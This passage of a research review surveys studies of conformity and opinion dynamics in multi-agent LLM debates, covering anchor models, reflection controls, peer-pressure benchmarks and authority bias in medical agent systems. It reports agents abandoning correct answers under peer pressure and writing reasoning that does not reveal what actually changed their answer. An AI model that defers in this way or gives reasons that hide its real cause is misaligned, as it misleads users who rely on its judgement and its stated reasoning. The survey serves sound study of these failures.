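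*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both models to groups of five identical agents that started from different stances and discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted most groups fairly well and Mistral Large least well. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so the agents gave little weight to their starting opinions. The researchers kept each agent's first message in its prompt for these runs, which may have produced some of the anchoring to starting opinions they measured.

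Starting opinions mattered even less in groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and never found a weight above 0.04 on the starting opinion. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion shared by all agents in a group improved predictions far more, reducing the error in the group's predicted average opinion by up to 88%. In several groups, a version without any influence between agents predicted at least as well as the others.

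Probine and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pull may come from how they turned messages into numbers. If the pull is real, however, agents can drift towards an authority's view because their model is already biased towards it, and agreement would then rise without the authority influencing anyone.

Constant weights are only an approximation. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fits the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the early rounds of ten-round discussions and uses it to predict the later ones. The model captured much of what followed, but the later rounds were "not perfectly stationary", meaning that the process changed somewhat over time.

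Most of these models are fairly old. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sets an agent's stubbornness using an update of the Friedkin–Johnsen form, then recovers that stubbornness from the conversation. This suggests that developers can set how readily an agent yields, but it provides little evidence of how readily these models yield by default.

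### Moving beyond every starting opinion

If three agents initially put the probability of COVID at 50%, 55% and 60%, averaging can never take any of them above 60%. The Friedkin–Johnsen model has the same limit, because the starting opinions it includes in the average are also within that range. Real groups of agents sometimes exceed it. In one discussion between three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 60% to 93%, higher than any agent's starting estimate.

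Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, explain this with an "anchor", a belief that each agent keeps returning to whatever its peers say. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on ten cases in which agents had to choose among 42 diseases from a list of symptoms. Three copies of one model formed a ring, and each saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. The agents gave probabilities for the five diseases they considered most likely, then revised them over five rounds. Each model discussed every case three times, for a total of 30 discussions per model.

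The fitted equation, in words, is:

new belief = old belief + α × (neighbour's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. Without the anchor (β = 0), the equation becomes DeGroot's model. If the anchor is the agent's starting opinion, the equation becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The anchor can also lie outside the range of starting opinions, and it then pulls the group out of that range.

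Suppose three agents all start at 0.60 and all have an anchor at 0.95. Because they agree, they exert no pull on one another. With β = 0.34, the average that Pokharel and Dantu found for Llama, each agent's belief still rises to 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91 over five rounds. Each would have moved the same way alone, although an observer might think they were persuading one another.

Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from some repetitions of a case and tried to predict the changes in another. In the scores below, 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than predicting the average change, and a negative score means they were worse than that.

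| Model | Discussions going more than 10 points beyond the starting range | DeGroot score | Friedkin–Johnsen score | Anchor model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Only Llama's results clearly support the anchor model. The average strength of the anchor's pull was nearly the same in all three language models (0.34 to 0.36), but Llama's anchors typically lay 33 points outside the starting range for the correct disease, compared with 10 points for the others. Llama's groups were pulled further but ended on the correct disease less often, in 43% of discussions compared with 57% for each of the other models.

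Small movements outside the range of the starting values mean little, because chance alone would often produce them. Pokharel and Dantu compared three starting values with 15 later ones, and if all 18 were independent random draws, the highest would come from a later round 83% of the time. When they counted every movement of more than 2 points outside the range, about 75% of discussions qualified for every model. Llama's average overshoot of 22 points is harder to attribute to chance, although its answers also varied more. The better evidence is that anchors estimated from some of Llama's discussions helped predict others.

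The estimates of individual agents' anchors are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the strength of the pull included zero for 46% of Llama's agents and 87% of gpt-oss-20b's. Pokharel and Dantu fitted early and late rounds separately to check whether the anchors moved during a discussion, but there were too few rounds to tell. Their results therefore can't establish that the pull stays constant.

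None of these agents had an authoritative title, but if an authority's answer happened to be close to the other agents' anchors, agreement with it would rise each round in the same way.

### When a small majority takes over

Averaging doesn't explain how a group with a slight preference ends up almost unanimous. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets, in which many small parts influence one another until most point the same way. Agents choose between two options, coded as +1 and −1, and *m* is the average of their choices. An even split gives *m* = 0 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The update is:

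*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λ × *n* × *m*(*t*) + bias) / *T*] + random variation

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. λ is conformity, *n* is roughly the number of peers each agent sees, and the bias is the agents' own preference for one option. *T* is the sampling temperature, and higher values make a model's answers more random.

The outcome depends on whether λ*n*/*T* exceeds about 1. In a large group with no bias, split 55 to 45, the majority shrinks to 52.5% after one round if the ratio is 0.5, and then continues toward an even split. If the ratio is 2, the majority grows to 60%, 69%, 82% and 93% over four rounds. The bias isn't part of this ratio, but it can create the initial majority and so decide which option wins. In groups of three to ten agents, chance variation makes the change around the threshold gradual.

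In Okawa's model, an agent's next choice depends on how the group leans and not on the agent's own last answer. With a ratio of 2, an agent in the minority therefore joins the majority with probability 60% in the first round and 93% in the fourth, although its conformity never changes. A rising switching rate would be evidence against the invented model with constant *h*, but it could simply reflect a growing majority behind the authority rather than rising deference. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare titled and untitled agents backed by equally large majorities.

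Okawa tested the predictions with 11 models from five families, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Agents chose between two meaningless symbols, or decided whether to assign a set of tasks to Jane or John. Neither choice had a correct answer, so any strong consensus counted as biased. Okawa could adjust the initial bias by making a model more likely to output one option. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to near-unanimity within a few rounds, while higher temperatures kept groups more divided.

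Temperature is a confounded test of conformity because copies of a model with the same preference also answer more alike at low temperature when they have no contact with one another. Stronger evidence is that groups ended less united when each agent saw fewer peers, as the formula predicts.

The fitted values of λ were positive for DeepSeek and Llama but negative for the GPT models, which would mean that GPT agents tend to move away from the majority. A negative λ can't cross the threshold, yet GPT-4.1 Nano is one of the models Okawa uses to illustrate the transition to biased consensus. If the fits are right, its agents must have agreed because they shared a bias rather than because they conformed.

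Similar patterns appeared in two more realistic tasks. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios. In the other, six GPT-3.5 agents judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At low temperature, both tasks produced agreement within a round or two. The portfolios were dominated by American companies, and the judges strongly preferred GPT-3.5's own answers.

Okawa's symbol and task-assignment experiments gave the agents no expert roles, so the results can't show whether a title adds to the pull of a majority. They do suggest that mixing models weakens that pull. In groups of three identical agents, *m* ended between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the bias Okawa applied. When the three were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, the range narrowed to between −0.5 and 0.2. The medical systems in the audit ran all their agents on the same model, which would make it easier for a shared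 leaning to spread through the group.

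## Debate compared with reconsidering alone

Agents can seem to persuade one another when each is changing its answer on its own, as in the anchor model that Pokharel and Dantu fitted. A reflection control, in which each agent reconsiders alone, can show how much the peers contributed to the changes, but it needs as many revisions as the debate because each revision is another chance to change an answer.

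An agent can change its answer without hearing from other agents. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The agent may also catch a mistake on a second attempt, or take a request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

Even when an agent does give way to a peer, the cause may be uncertainty rather than deference. An agent that is unsure which of two answers is right needs little persuading, whoever its peer is. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes models' tendency to abandon an answer despite complete certainty from their tendency to yield more often the less certain they are, and finds both in frontier and open-weight models.

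### Five agents and one revision

Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions. The analysis covers 1,040 of these, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent then revised its answer under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time. In the first, it saw only its own answer. In the second, it also saw the answers of its four peers, and in the third, it saw the peers' reasons as well. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider the question.

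| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Own answer only | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers too | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed when agents reconsidered them with no peer visible, compared with half in the full debate. Without the no-peer control, an observer would have attributed far too many of the changes to peer influence.

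Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't give the number of agents that followed a peer. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.30%) adopted a peer's answer when they saw only their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues count these 960 as conforming. Another 134 changed to an answer that no peer had given. Conversely, 581 agents changed their answer when reconsidering alone but kept it when they could see their peers' answers.

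These 581 cases suggest that chance may account for a good part of the 960. If the peers' answers had no effect, about as many agents should change only with peers visible as change only when alone. In fact, 1,094 changed only with peers visible and 581 only when alone, so the peers clearly had some effect. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the control only once per agent and that this could make them miss some conformity. It could also make them overcount it. Running the control several times per agent would give a more reliable figure.

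### Which changes helped

Of the 960 agents that followed a peer, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 gave up a correct answer and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. Of the 1,923 agents that changed their answer after reconsidering alone, 727 corrected a mistake and 452 gave up a correct answer. These agents made 1.6 corrections for every new mistake, compared with 1.2 for agents that followed a peer.

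That comparison is a little unfair to the peers, because 49.2% of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no correct peer to follow. Wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the correct answer in 33.1% of cases, and correct agents adopted a wrong answer in 24.4%. Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the agent's original answer.

Compared with reconsidering alone, the full debate changed 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, so the group decisions were no more accurate overall. It also used 57% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Individual accuracy could rise while the accuracy of the vote stayed the same, because an agent that corrects itself doesn't change the outcome if the majority was already right.

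Warning the agents about conformity did not help either. Hao and colleagues used the agents' initial answers to predict which agents would follow a peer, then told the 20% most likely to do so not to change "merely because other agents selected a different option". Among these agents, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### The number of peers on each side

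Whether an agent followed its peers depended heavily on how many of them agreed with it. The table covers agents that started with a correct answer and kept it when reconsidering alone.

| Peers sharing the agent's correct answer | Switched to a peer's wrong answer, seeing answers only | Switched, seeing answers and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
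| None | 68.4% | 95.9% |

Part of this gradient must come from the questions. An agent whose four peers all chose something else is probably facing a hard question, and may be less sure of its own answer. Hao and colleagues therefore ran another test that kept the questions fixed and used constructed peer answers. They took 250 agents with a wrong answer and showed each of them answers from four peers, varying how many were correct. The share of agents that ended up correct was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

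The large jump between one correct peer and two is strong evidence of conformity, because these agents saw no reasons for their peers' answers. It also supports the idea that conformity can build on itself as a majority grows, although Hao and colleagues tested only one revision and so couldn't observe this directly.

Models were also more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when the peer gave reasons for it. In a further experiment, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus each saw a correct answer labelled as their own and a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave no reasons and in 87.0% when it gave a plausible false explanation. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen. The researchers had chosen cases in which GPT-4o agents seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than in an ordinary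 debate.

Empty reasoning made only GPT-4o more likely to adopt an answer. A vague paragraph about how well the answer fitted the question raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by 13.4 points compared with a bare claim that the answer was correct, but it lowered DeepSeek's rate by 12.0 points and hardly affected Qwen's.

### Different models, different baselines

The control gave very different results when Hao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the other two models:

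| Model | Pairs on disputed questions | Changed when alone | Of the rest, adopted a peer's answer | Corrected / harmed / still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 37.0% | 29.3% | 349 / 295 / 316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.9% | 21.9% | 40 / 39 / 57 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.1% | 38.7% | 39 / 37 / 93 |

Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in 74.1% of cases when reconsidering alone but in only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so the peers made it more stable. Without the control, the 47.8% would look like strong peer influence. The control also excludes so many of Qwen's answers that the model's conformity rate is based on only 437 cases, in which its answers were unusually stable.

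The control's results also depend on its wording and on whether the agent can see its earlier answer. With its previous answer visible, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. When it answered the same questions repeatedly without seeing an earlier answer, 22.4% of response pairs differed. Seeing its earlier answer therefore seems to make an agent less likely to change it, so a control that includes this answer will produce fewer changes than one that starts afresh.

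### Three agents over twelve rounds

A single revision can't show whether agreement keeps growing. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates of three and twelve rounds, each with a reflection control of the same length. Three copies of one model first answered independently. In every later round, each agent read its own previous response and those of the other two, then answered again. The control used the same messages with the other agents' responses removed.

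The researchers tested three fairly small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their 2,400 questions cover factual knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgement, and requests that a model might have to refuse. The three-round debates used all the questions, and the twelve-round debates used 600. The accuracy results cover only the 1,700 questions that have a reference answer.

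| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Extra unanimous wrong answers after 3 rounds of debate, compared with reflection | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Groups split 2–1 that became unanimous on the initial majority's answer, as a share of those that became unanimous | 76% | 73% | 83% |

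The unanimity figures cover only questions on which the agents disagreed at the start. Over a third of the groups became unanimous even when the agents had no contact. This is partly a result of selecting disputed questions, because an agent that gave an unusual answer by chance will often return to its more usual answer on the next attempt. With debate, the share of groups that became unanimous was about 60 percentage points higher, although the agents may not state every disagreement in what they write.

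Across all 600 questions the difference was much smaller, because the agents agreed on most from the beginning. Qwen's groups were unanimous on 99.3% of questions after debate and 83.6% after reflection.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found a much larger effect of reconsidering alone. On a fixed set of 291 questions, one round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%. Asking agents to take a second look without showing them their peers' responses reproduced 79.6% of that increase, bringing unanimity to about 84%. The agents in the experiment by Batra and colleagues reread their own full responses before each revision, which may have kept them closer to their original answers. The studies also used different questions and prompts. Neither the 36% reflection rate nor GPT-4o's 37% rate of changed answers can therefore be assumed to apply to other debates, so each debate needs its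 own control in which agents reconsider alone.

Debate doesn't always produce more agreement than reconsidering alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer difficult mathematics and science questions over three rounds, and measured the share of agents that gave the most common answer. On the mathematics questions, this share was higher after debate than after reconsidering alone for Qwen2.5-7B (83.5% against 73.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (67.6% against 46.5%), but lower for Ministral-3-8B (42.3% against 55.2%). Ministral agents that had the correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning, which seems to have confused them without increasing agreement.

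Bertalanič and Fortuna also included a run in which agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer but gave them no answer to follow. With all three models, agreement stayed slightly below the level reached when agents reconsidered alone. For Qwen on the mathematics questions, for example, it was 71.4%. A longer prompt was not enough to raise agreement, which counts against the simplest version of the context accumulation explanation.

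### Where the consensus came from

Most changes of answer in Batra and colleagues' debates came early, as in the conversations that Choi and colleagues recorded. After the first round of revision, 90% of Qwen's debating groups, 70% of Llama's and 88% of Gemma's did not change their answers again. When agents reconsidered alone, the corresponding shares were 80%, 14% and 67%. Llama's agents kept changing their answers when alone, so for them debate mainly made answers more stable.

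Among groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous in three rounds, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer. With Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Llama's groups kept the initial majority's answer in 64% of the cases that ended correctly and 80% of those that ended wrongly, so overturning the majority was more often an improvement.

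These debates among equals give a baseline for studying authority. A lone agent won over both of its peers in at most 17% to 27% of the groups that became unanimous. The true share may be lower, because some groups may have agreed on an answer that nobody gave at first. If an agent with a title wins from the same position much more often, the title is a plausible reason.

Debate improved accuracy only slightly. Compared with a vote on the agents' initial answers, three rounds of debate raised the group's accuracy by 1.2 points for both Qwen and Gemma. Llama's accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. It gained on the safety questions but lost about four points on factual knowledge and reasoning.

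Unanimous errors were more common after debate than after reflection with all three models. For Qwen, all three agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflection. For Llama, the shares were 19.2% after debate and 11.8% after reflection. When the initial majority was wrong, all three Qwen agents ended on that wrong answer in 76% of cases after debate, compared with 54% after reflection. Debate therefore removed disagreement that could have warned a user of an error.

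### Answers fixed before the reasoning

An agent that changes its answer in a debate usually writes an argument for the new one. Batra and colleagues tested whether writing this argument leads to the change. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written, and made the model choose an option straight after the prompt. If it chose the answer the agent later gave, they counted the change as settled before the agent wrote anything.

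| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changes already fixed, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the answer changes during debate, the model would already have given the new answer before the agent wrote its reasoning. The transcript can therefore look like careful reconsideration even though the peers' messages had already determined the answer. This makes deference harder to detect from what the agents write, because their written reasons may not mention what changed the answer.

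The gap between debate and reflection probably overstates the role of peers somewhat. In a debate, the answer an agent switches to usually appears in a message it has just read. An agent reflecting alone sees only its old answer, so if it chooses immediately, it will tend to repeat that answer, even if further thought might lead it to a different one.

One of the checks also does not clearly support the researchers' conclusion that text merely resembling reasoning fails to preserve the effect. When they inserted Qwen's reasoning about a different question before forcing the choice, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6. Most of the shrinkage came from the reflection figure, which rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate figure fell only to 52.6%. Peer influence may therefore have largely persisted despite the unrelated text. The number of extra words does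 not explain the result, because a neutral sentence repeated to the same length left the gap intact.

An early decision can still be a response to the peers' arguments, because the agent has already read them. Batra and colleagues removed either the answers or the reasons from the peers' messages and measured how far Qwen's preference moved towards a peer's answer. The reasons alone moved it more than twice as far as the answers alone, so pure conformity does not fully explain these agents' behaviour.

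Reasoning seems to matter less when the measure is how many answers change. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, the peers' answers without reasoning reproduced 91.5% of the increase in unanimity. Random answers with stock justifications reproduced 69%, and 89.5% of the changes they caused were to whichever random answer had the majority. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if a bare answer is often enough to change an undecided agent's answer and reasons then strengthen its preference. The random answers are particularly good evidence of conformity because a majority chosen at random contains no information about the question.

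### How many independent opinions remain

Three agents that agree provide less confirmation if they tend to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective independent voters:

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the agents' correctness. At *r* = 0, one agent's mistake on a question doesn't make another agent's mistake more likely, and the group counts as three voters. At *r* = 1, the agents are always right or wrong together, and the group counts as one. With *r* = 0.2, the result is 3 / 1.4, or about 2.14 voters. With *r* = 0.93, it is 3 / 2.86, or about 1.05.

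For a group of any size *k*, the formula is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The result is usually less than *k*, even for agents that never communicate. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that this happens with copies of one model because some questions are harder than others, so the copies tend to fail on the same ones.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

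Debate reduces the number of effective voters more than reflection does. On questions that the agents initially disagreed about, Batra and colleagues found 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. The debating groups still had 1.51 to 1.87 after the first round, so they continued to lose independence even though few agents changed their answers later on. A few late switches can have this effect because they remove the last disagreements.

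Using only disputed questions makes the contrast larger. On all questions with a reference answer, groups had 1.07 effective voters after three rounds of debate and 1.27 to 1.62 after reflection. The measure also partly repeats the finding about unanimity, because three agents who always give the same answer are always right or wrong together. The formula then gives exactly 1, whether they checked the evidence or copied one another. A value near 1 means that the final agreement shouldn't count as three separate confirmations, but not that the answer is worse. In these debates, the groups were about as accurate as the initial vote.

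### Consensus among equals

No agent in these debates ranked above the others. Hao and colleagues identified peers only by numbers, and Batra and colleagues used identical copies of a model, although a separate experiment in their paper attached a professional status or a track record to single messages. The near-unanimity after twelve rounds therefore can't be authority bias. The agents would have reached some of that agreement alone, and the rest came from reading what their equals wrote.

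If a Radiologist agent already had one peer on its side, the same process would usually bring a third agent over, even if the Radiologist had a different title. A reflection control could show how much such influence between experts contributes to the rise in authority bias in medical systems such as MedAgents. The Internist and the Surgeon would revise their answers as often as usual but without reading the synthesizer's report, and the synthesizer would merge their answers after each round. If authority bias in its reports still rose, the rise would need another explanation, such as the synthesizer copying its own earlier reasoning.

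## Trust built up over earlier rounds

The agents in Batra and colleagues' debates all had equal rank, but an agent could still gain authority over its peers by being right repeatedly. If the Radiologist had read the last five scans correctly, the Internist would have a better reason than a job title to defer to the Radiologist on the sixth. Deference would then grow with experience, and some of that growth would be justified.

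### Peers with a perfect record, good or bad

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces a test of this called BenchForm. It uses 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. One model, the subject, answers after six other "players", whose answers the researchers write.

Under the Trust protocol, the prompt first shows five earlier questions of the same type, all of which the six players answered correctly. On the sixth question, they all give the same wrong answer. Under the Doubt protocol, the players get the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. In a simpler protocol, Wrong Guidance, the players give a wrong answer and the prompt shows no earlier questions.

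The conformity rate is the share of the questions the subject answered correctly alone that it gets wrong under a protocol. Under Trust, a high rate suggests the subject follows its peers. Under Doubt, the peers are right, so a high rate means the subject rejects their answer, which is nearly the opposite of conformity. The independence rate is the share of the questions the subject answered correctly alone that it gets right under both Trust and Doubt.

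The table gives conformity rates, in per cent, for the largest model of each of five series. All five date from 2024.

| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

A good record raised the average rate from 23.5% in the first column to 31.3% in the second, mostly because of Llama3-70B and GPT-4o. In the full results for twelve models, the rate rose in six and fell in the other six, which included every model with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The history may have helped these small models in another way, since it also gives them five worked examples of the task.

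The conformity rate has no reflection control, meaning a second attempt by the model without peers. On Web of Lies, a set of true-or-false puzzles, Llama3-70B working alone got 50.0% right, no better than guessing, so it would have lost many of those correct answers on a second attempt even without peers.

Chance can't explain the Doubt results, however. In one task, the subject picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Llama3-70B got 69.7% right alone and 1.7% right under Doubt. It almost always chose the option its discredited peers had not chosen. If it had ignored them, its score would have stayed near 70%.

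### One earlier round or five

Weng and colleagues varied the number of earlier rounds from one to five. Llama3-70B's conformity rate rose from 33.9% to 44.4% under Trust and from 62.3% to 69.9% under Doubt, while its independence fell from 35.1% to 28.6%. Qwen2-72B's independence fell from 61.1% to 57.6%.

The rise under Trust looks like growing deference, but the setup differs from a medical debate. The subject read a script in which six players had been right one to five times before, each time on another question and with no argument. Agents in a medical debate read several rounds of argument about a single case.

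Most of the effect also came from the first round of history. Llama3-70B's rate rose from 14.7% with no history to 33.9% after one round and 44.4% after five. GPT-4o's rose from 24.4% to 37.7% after one round, then barely changed, reaching 37.9% after five. GPT-4o's distrust grew more steadily, from 17.8% to 26.6% under Doubt, and Llama3.1-405B's rose from 28.3% to 43.2%. Weng and colleagues conclude that longer interaction makes GPT-4o more doubtful rather than more trusting.

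The subject may be continuing a pattern in its prompt, as language models readily do, rather than judging its peers' reliability. The script includes the subject's own past answers, which are always correct, so the history shows it always agreeing with its peers under Trust and always disagreeing with them under Doubt. A model that continued this pattern would follow its peers under Trust and contradict them under Doubt, and a longer history would strengthen the pattern. A history in which the peers were right and the subject was wrong, with the correct answers marked, would separate the two explanations. An agent that had learned to trust its peers would follow them, while one that continued the pattern would contradict them.

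The number of peers mattered more than the number of rounds. When Weng and colleagues reduced the majority from six players to three, Llama3-70B's rate under Doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, and GPT-4o's rate under Trust fell from 37.9% to 17.3%.

Under Trust, two models made more errors when one of the six players gave the right answer than when all six were wrong. The error rate was 29.7% against 15.3% for Llama3.1-405B, and 39.9% against about 30% for Qwen2-72B. Weng and colleagues suggest that one dissenting voice can make conformity worse. But they had also changed the dissenter's history, so that it had been wrong in every earlier round. The models could easily have taken support from such a player as evidence against the right answer, which would mean they were tracking individual players.

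This kind of trust is sometimes easy to undo. When a further prompt asked GPT-4o to re-evaluate its answer and prioritise its own judgement, its rate under Trust dropped from 37.9% to 11.0%. But the same prompt raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 30.5% to 45.0%.

### Past agreement and present behaviour

In BenchForm, the peers are either always right or always wrong until the last question, when they switch. The KAIROS benchmark, used in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), varies the peers' past and present behaviour separately. A model first answers each of 3,000 questions alone, then answers again alongside three to six scripted peers. The second prompt includes four earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, a percentage called the trust level.

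On the current question, a peer either supports the model's original answer or opposes it. If the original answer was correct, an opposing peer gives the wrong option to which the model assigns either the highest or the lowest probability. If the original answer was wrong, an opposing peer gives either another wrong option or the correct answer.

The table shows what Qwen2.5-14B did at the two extremes.

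| | No past agreement | Full past agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer, peers support it | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Kept a correct answer, peers give the most plausible wrong option | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Kept a correct answer, peers give the least plausible wrong option | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Corrected a wrong answer, peers give the right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

The model was easier to mislead when its peers had agreed with it in earlier rounds. It gave up a correct answer for the least plausible option in 48.8% of cases when the peers had always agreed with it, compared with 26.4% when they never had. Corrections of wrong answers also rose, but by only 5.4 points.

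When its peers had not agreed with it before, the model resisted an implausible answer better than a plausible one. It no longer did so when they had agreed with it in every earlier round, possibly because it checked their answers less closely. Still, peers who had contradicted it in all four earlier rounds persuaded it to correct two thirds of its mistakes, so a large part of the peers' influence didn't depend on past agreement.

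The first row of the table shows that pattern copying can't be a general explanation. That row covers histories with no past agreement, where the model and its peers give different answers every time, much as under Doubt. A model that continued this pattern would drop a correct answer once its peers supported it, but Qwen2.5-14B kept 95.4% of such answers. Pattern copying could still apply to the Llama models, which reacted to Doubt much more strongly than Qwen2-72B did.

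In KAIROS, a peer's "trust" level is how often it agreed with the model, whether or not the model was right. A peer that shared all the model's mistakes would reach 100%. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, uses the more accurate term "rapport".

### Newer models without any history

None of these models is current. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Their experiment had no earlier rounds, so it measures how far a model moves towards peers it knows nothing about.

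Each model filled the blank in ten English sentences 100 times, which gave a distribution of its preferred words. For the "______ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". Each model then chose between pairs of words presented with two fillers, again 100 times, first alone and then after 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants had all chosen the word in the pair that the model chose less often. The conformity shift is the rise in how often the model picks that word.

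| The participants' word, paired with the model's favourite | Average shift with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

All six models conformed, but by different amounts. For words that a model often wrote itself, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an average shift of 22 points, and adding participants beyond five hardly changed the average.

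Peers thus had the most influence when they named an answer the model was already inclined to give. This agrees with BenchForm, where a good record mattered most on uncertain questions. When Llama3-70B recommended films, which is a matter of taste, wrong peers with no history lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 58.3%, and wrong peers with a perfect record lowered it to 22.7%. On a scheduling puzzle that the model solved 99.0% of the time alone, wrong peers with a perfect record lowered accuracy only to 91.0%.

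The results for frontier models come from ten sentences in which several words fit, so a model that changed its word seldom made a mistake. Still, they show that conformity is not limited to old or small models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that a group could lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, which would be one way for influence to build up over rounds. They did not test this, and every trial was a new conversation.

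### A professor or a good record

Agents in the medical systems have titles but no known track records. Batra and colleagues directly compared the influence of titles and track records. They showed a model a question, its own earlier response arguing for answer X, and one peer response arguing for answer Y. A short description introduced the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". A seventh condition omitted the description.

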